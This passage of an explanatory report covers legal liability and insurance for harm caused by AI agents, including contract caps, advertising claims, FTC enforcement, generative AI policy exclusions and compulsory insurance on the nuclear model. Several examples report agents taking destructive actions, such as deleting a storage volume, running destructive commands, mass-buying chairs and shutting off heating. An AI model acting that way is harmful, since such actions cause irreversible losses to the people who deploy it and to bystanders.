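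The Act's wording is narrower than those arguments might suggest. It refers to an individual's error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, so a court might not apply it when a shopper's own agent makes the mistake. The Act also only undoes transactions, so it can't restore a deleted storage volume.

Liability caps don't always hold, even between businesses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, but the ruling would rarely help a customer after an accident. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that customers will instead allege gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. In its example, a company asks for ten chairs and the agent buys one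 chair 1,000 times. Even a mistake that large doesn't by itself prove that the vendor was grossly negligent, so the customer would need other evidence.

A vendor's advertising can also undermine its disclaimers. Mayer Brown describes a claim of fraudulent inducement, in which a customer says it signed only because the vendor promised abilities the agent did not have. Anthropic's terms include a clause stating that they replace all other understandings about the service, which would make it harder to rely on a salesperson's promise. Such clauses often fail to defeat a fraud claim, however. A dispute of this kind might begin with a complaint like Crane's, that Cursor's maker had advertised protection against destructive commands.

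Regulators can act without a contract claim. In Keith's *Panel* (2026), a report on a discussion in Washington, the former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official Aaron Rieke explains that the ban on deceptive practices can apply to companies using AI. The FTC had already brought an AI marketing case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A vendor invites a similar complaint if it advertises an agent as safe to leave unattended while warning customers in its terms to check everything.

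### Insurance exclusions and new cover

A company that can't recover its loss from a vendor may turn to its insurer. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026.

| Form | Type of policy | Harm excluded if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
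| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Suppose an agent turns off a building's heating in winter, and a burst pipe floods the shop next door. Under the first form, the insurer could refuse to pay because the damage arose out of generative AI. The building's owner would then have a reason to make the token argument and blame the harness and the heating system for the flood. The argument would probably fail because many American courts read "arising out of" broadly, so the model would not have to be the only or closest cause.

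These exclusions would make little difference to vol-204, because general liability insurance pays for claims by outsiders, not for the company's own losses, and the standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. A cyber policy is more likely to pay for restoring data. But if it covers only attacks and system failures, the insurer may argue that an agent's use of a valid key was neither.

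Some insurers now sell cover for AI failures. In April 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy requires an agreed measure of normal performance. If an agent's rate of wrongful deletions rose from 1% to 5%, the policy might pay, but a single wrongful deletion by an agent whose rate was still 1% might not qualify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and independent tests. These tests could give vendors a financial reason to improve their harnesses if safer products get lower premiums.

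### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Voluntary insurance doesn't help victims of a company that chose not to buy it. Keith reports that the Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents. Weil's proposal to require insurance before a model is released has a similar aim.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits liability to that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses. The insurance also covers the operator's suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whose part failed before they can be paid.

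That last feature would be useful for AI agents, because the model developer, harness maker and deployer can each blame the others. But legislators would have to decide who counts as the operator. If they chose the deployer, thousands of small businesses would need insurance against disasters they could barely influence. If they chose the model developer, very few companies would share the cost. Six developers splitting a $16 billion fund equally would owe about $2.7 billion each.

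Panellists also warned that AI risks are difficult to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $500,000 loss. It would pay an average of $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, $10 million would cover the claims in more than 99% of years. But if all the companies use the same model, and one faulty update makes every agent delete the wrong files, the insurer could pay nothing for decades and then owe $500 million at once. The average would still be $5 million a year, but a $10 million reserve would cover only 2% of the claims.
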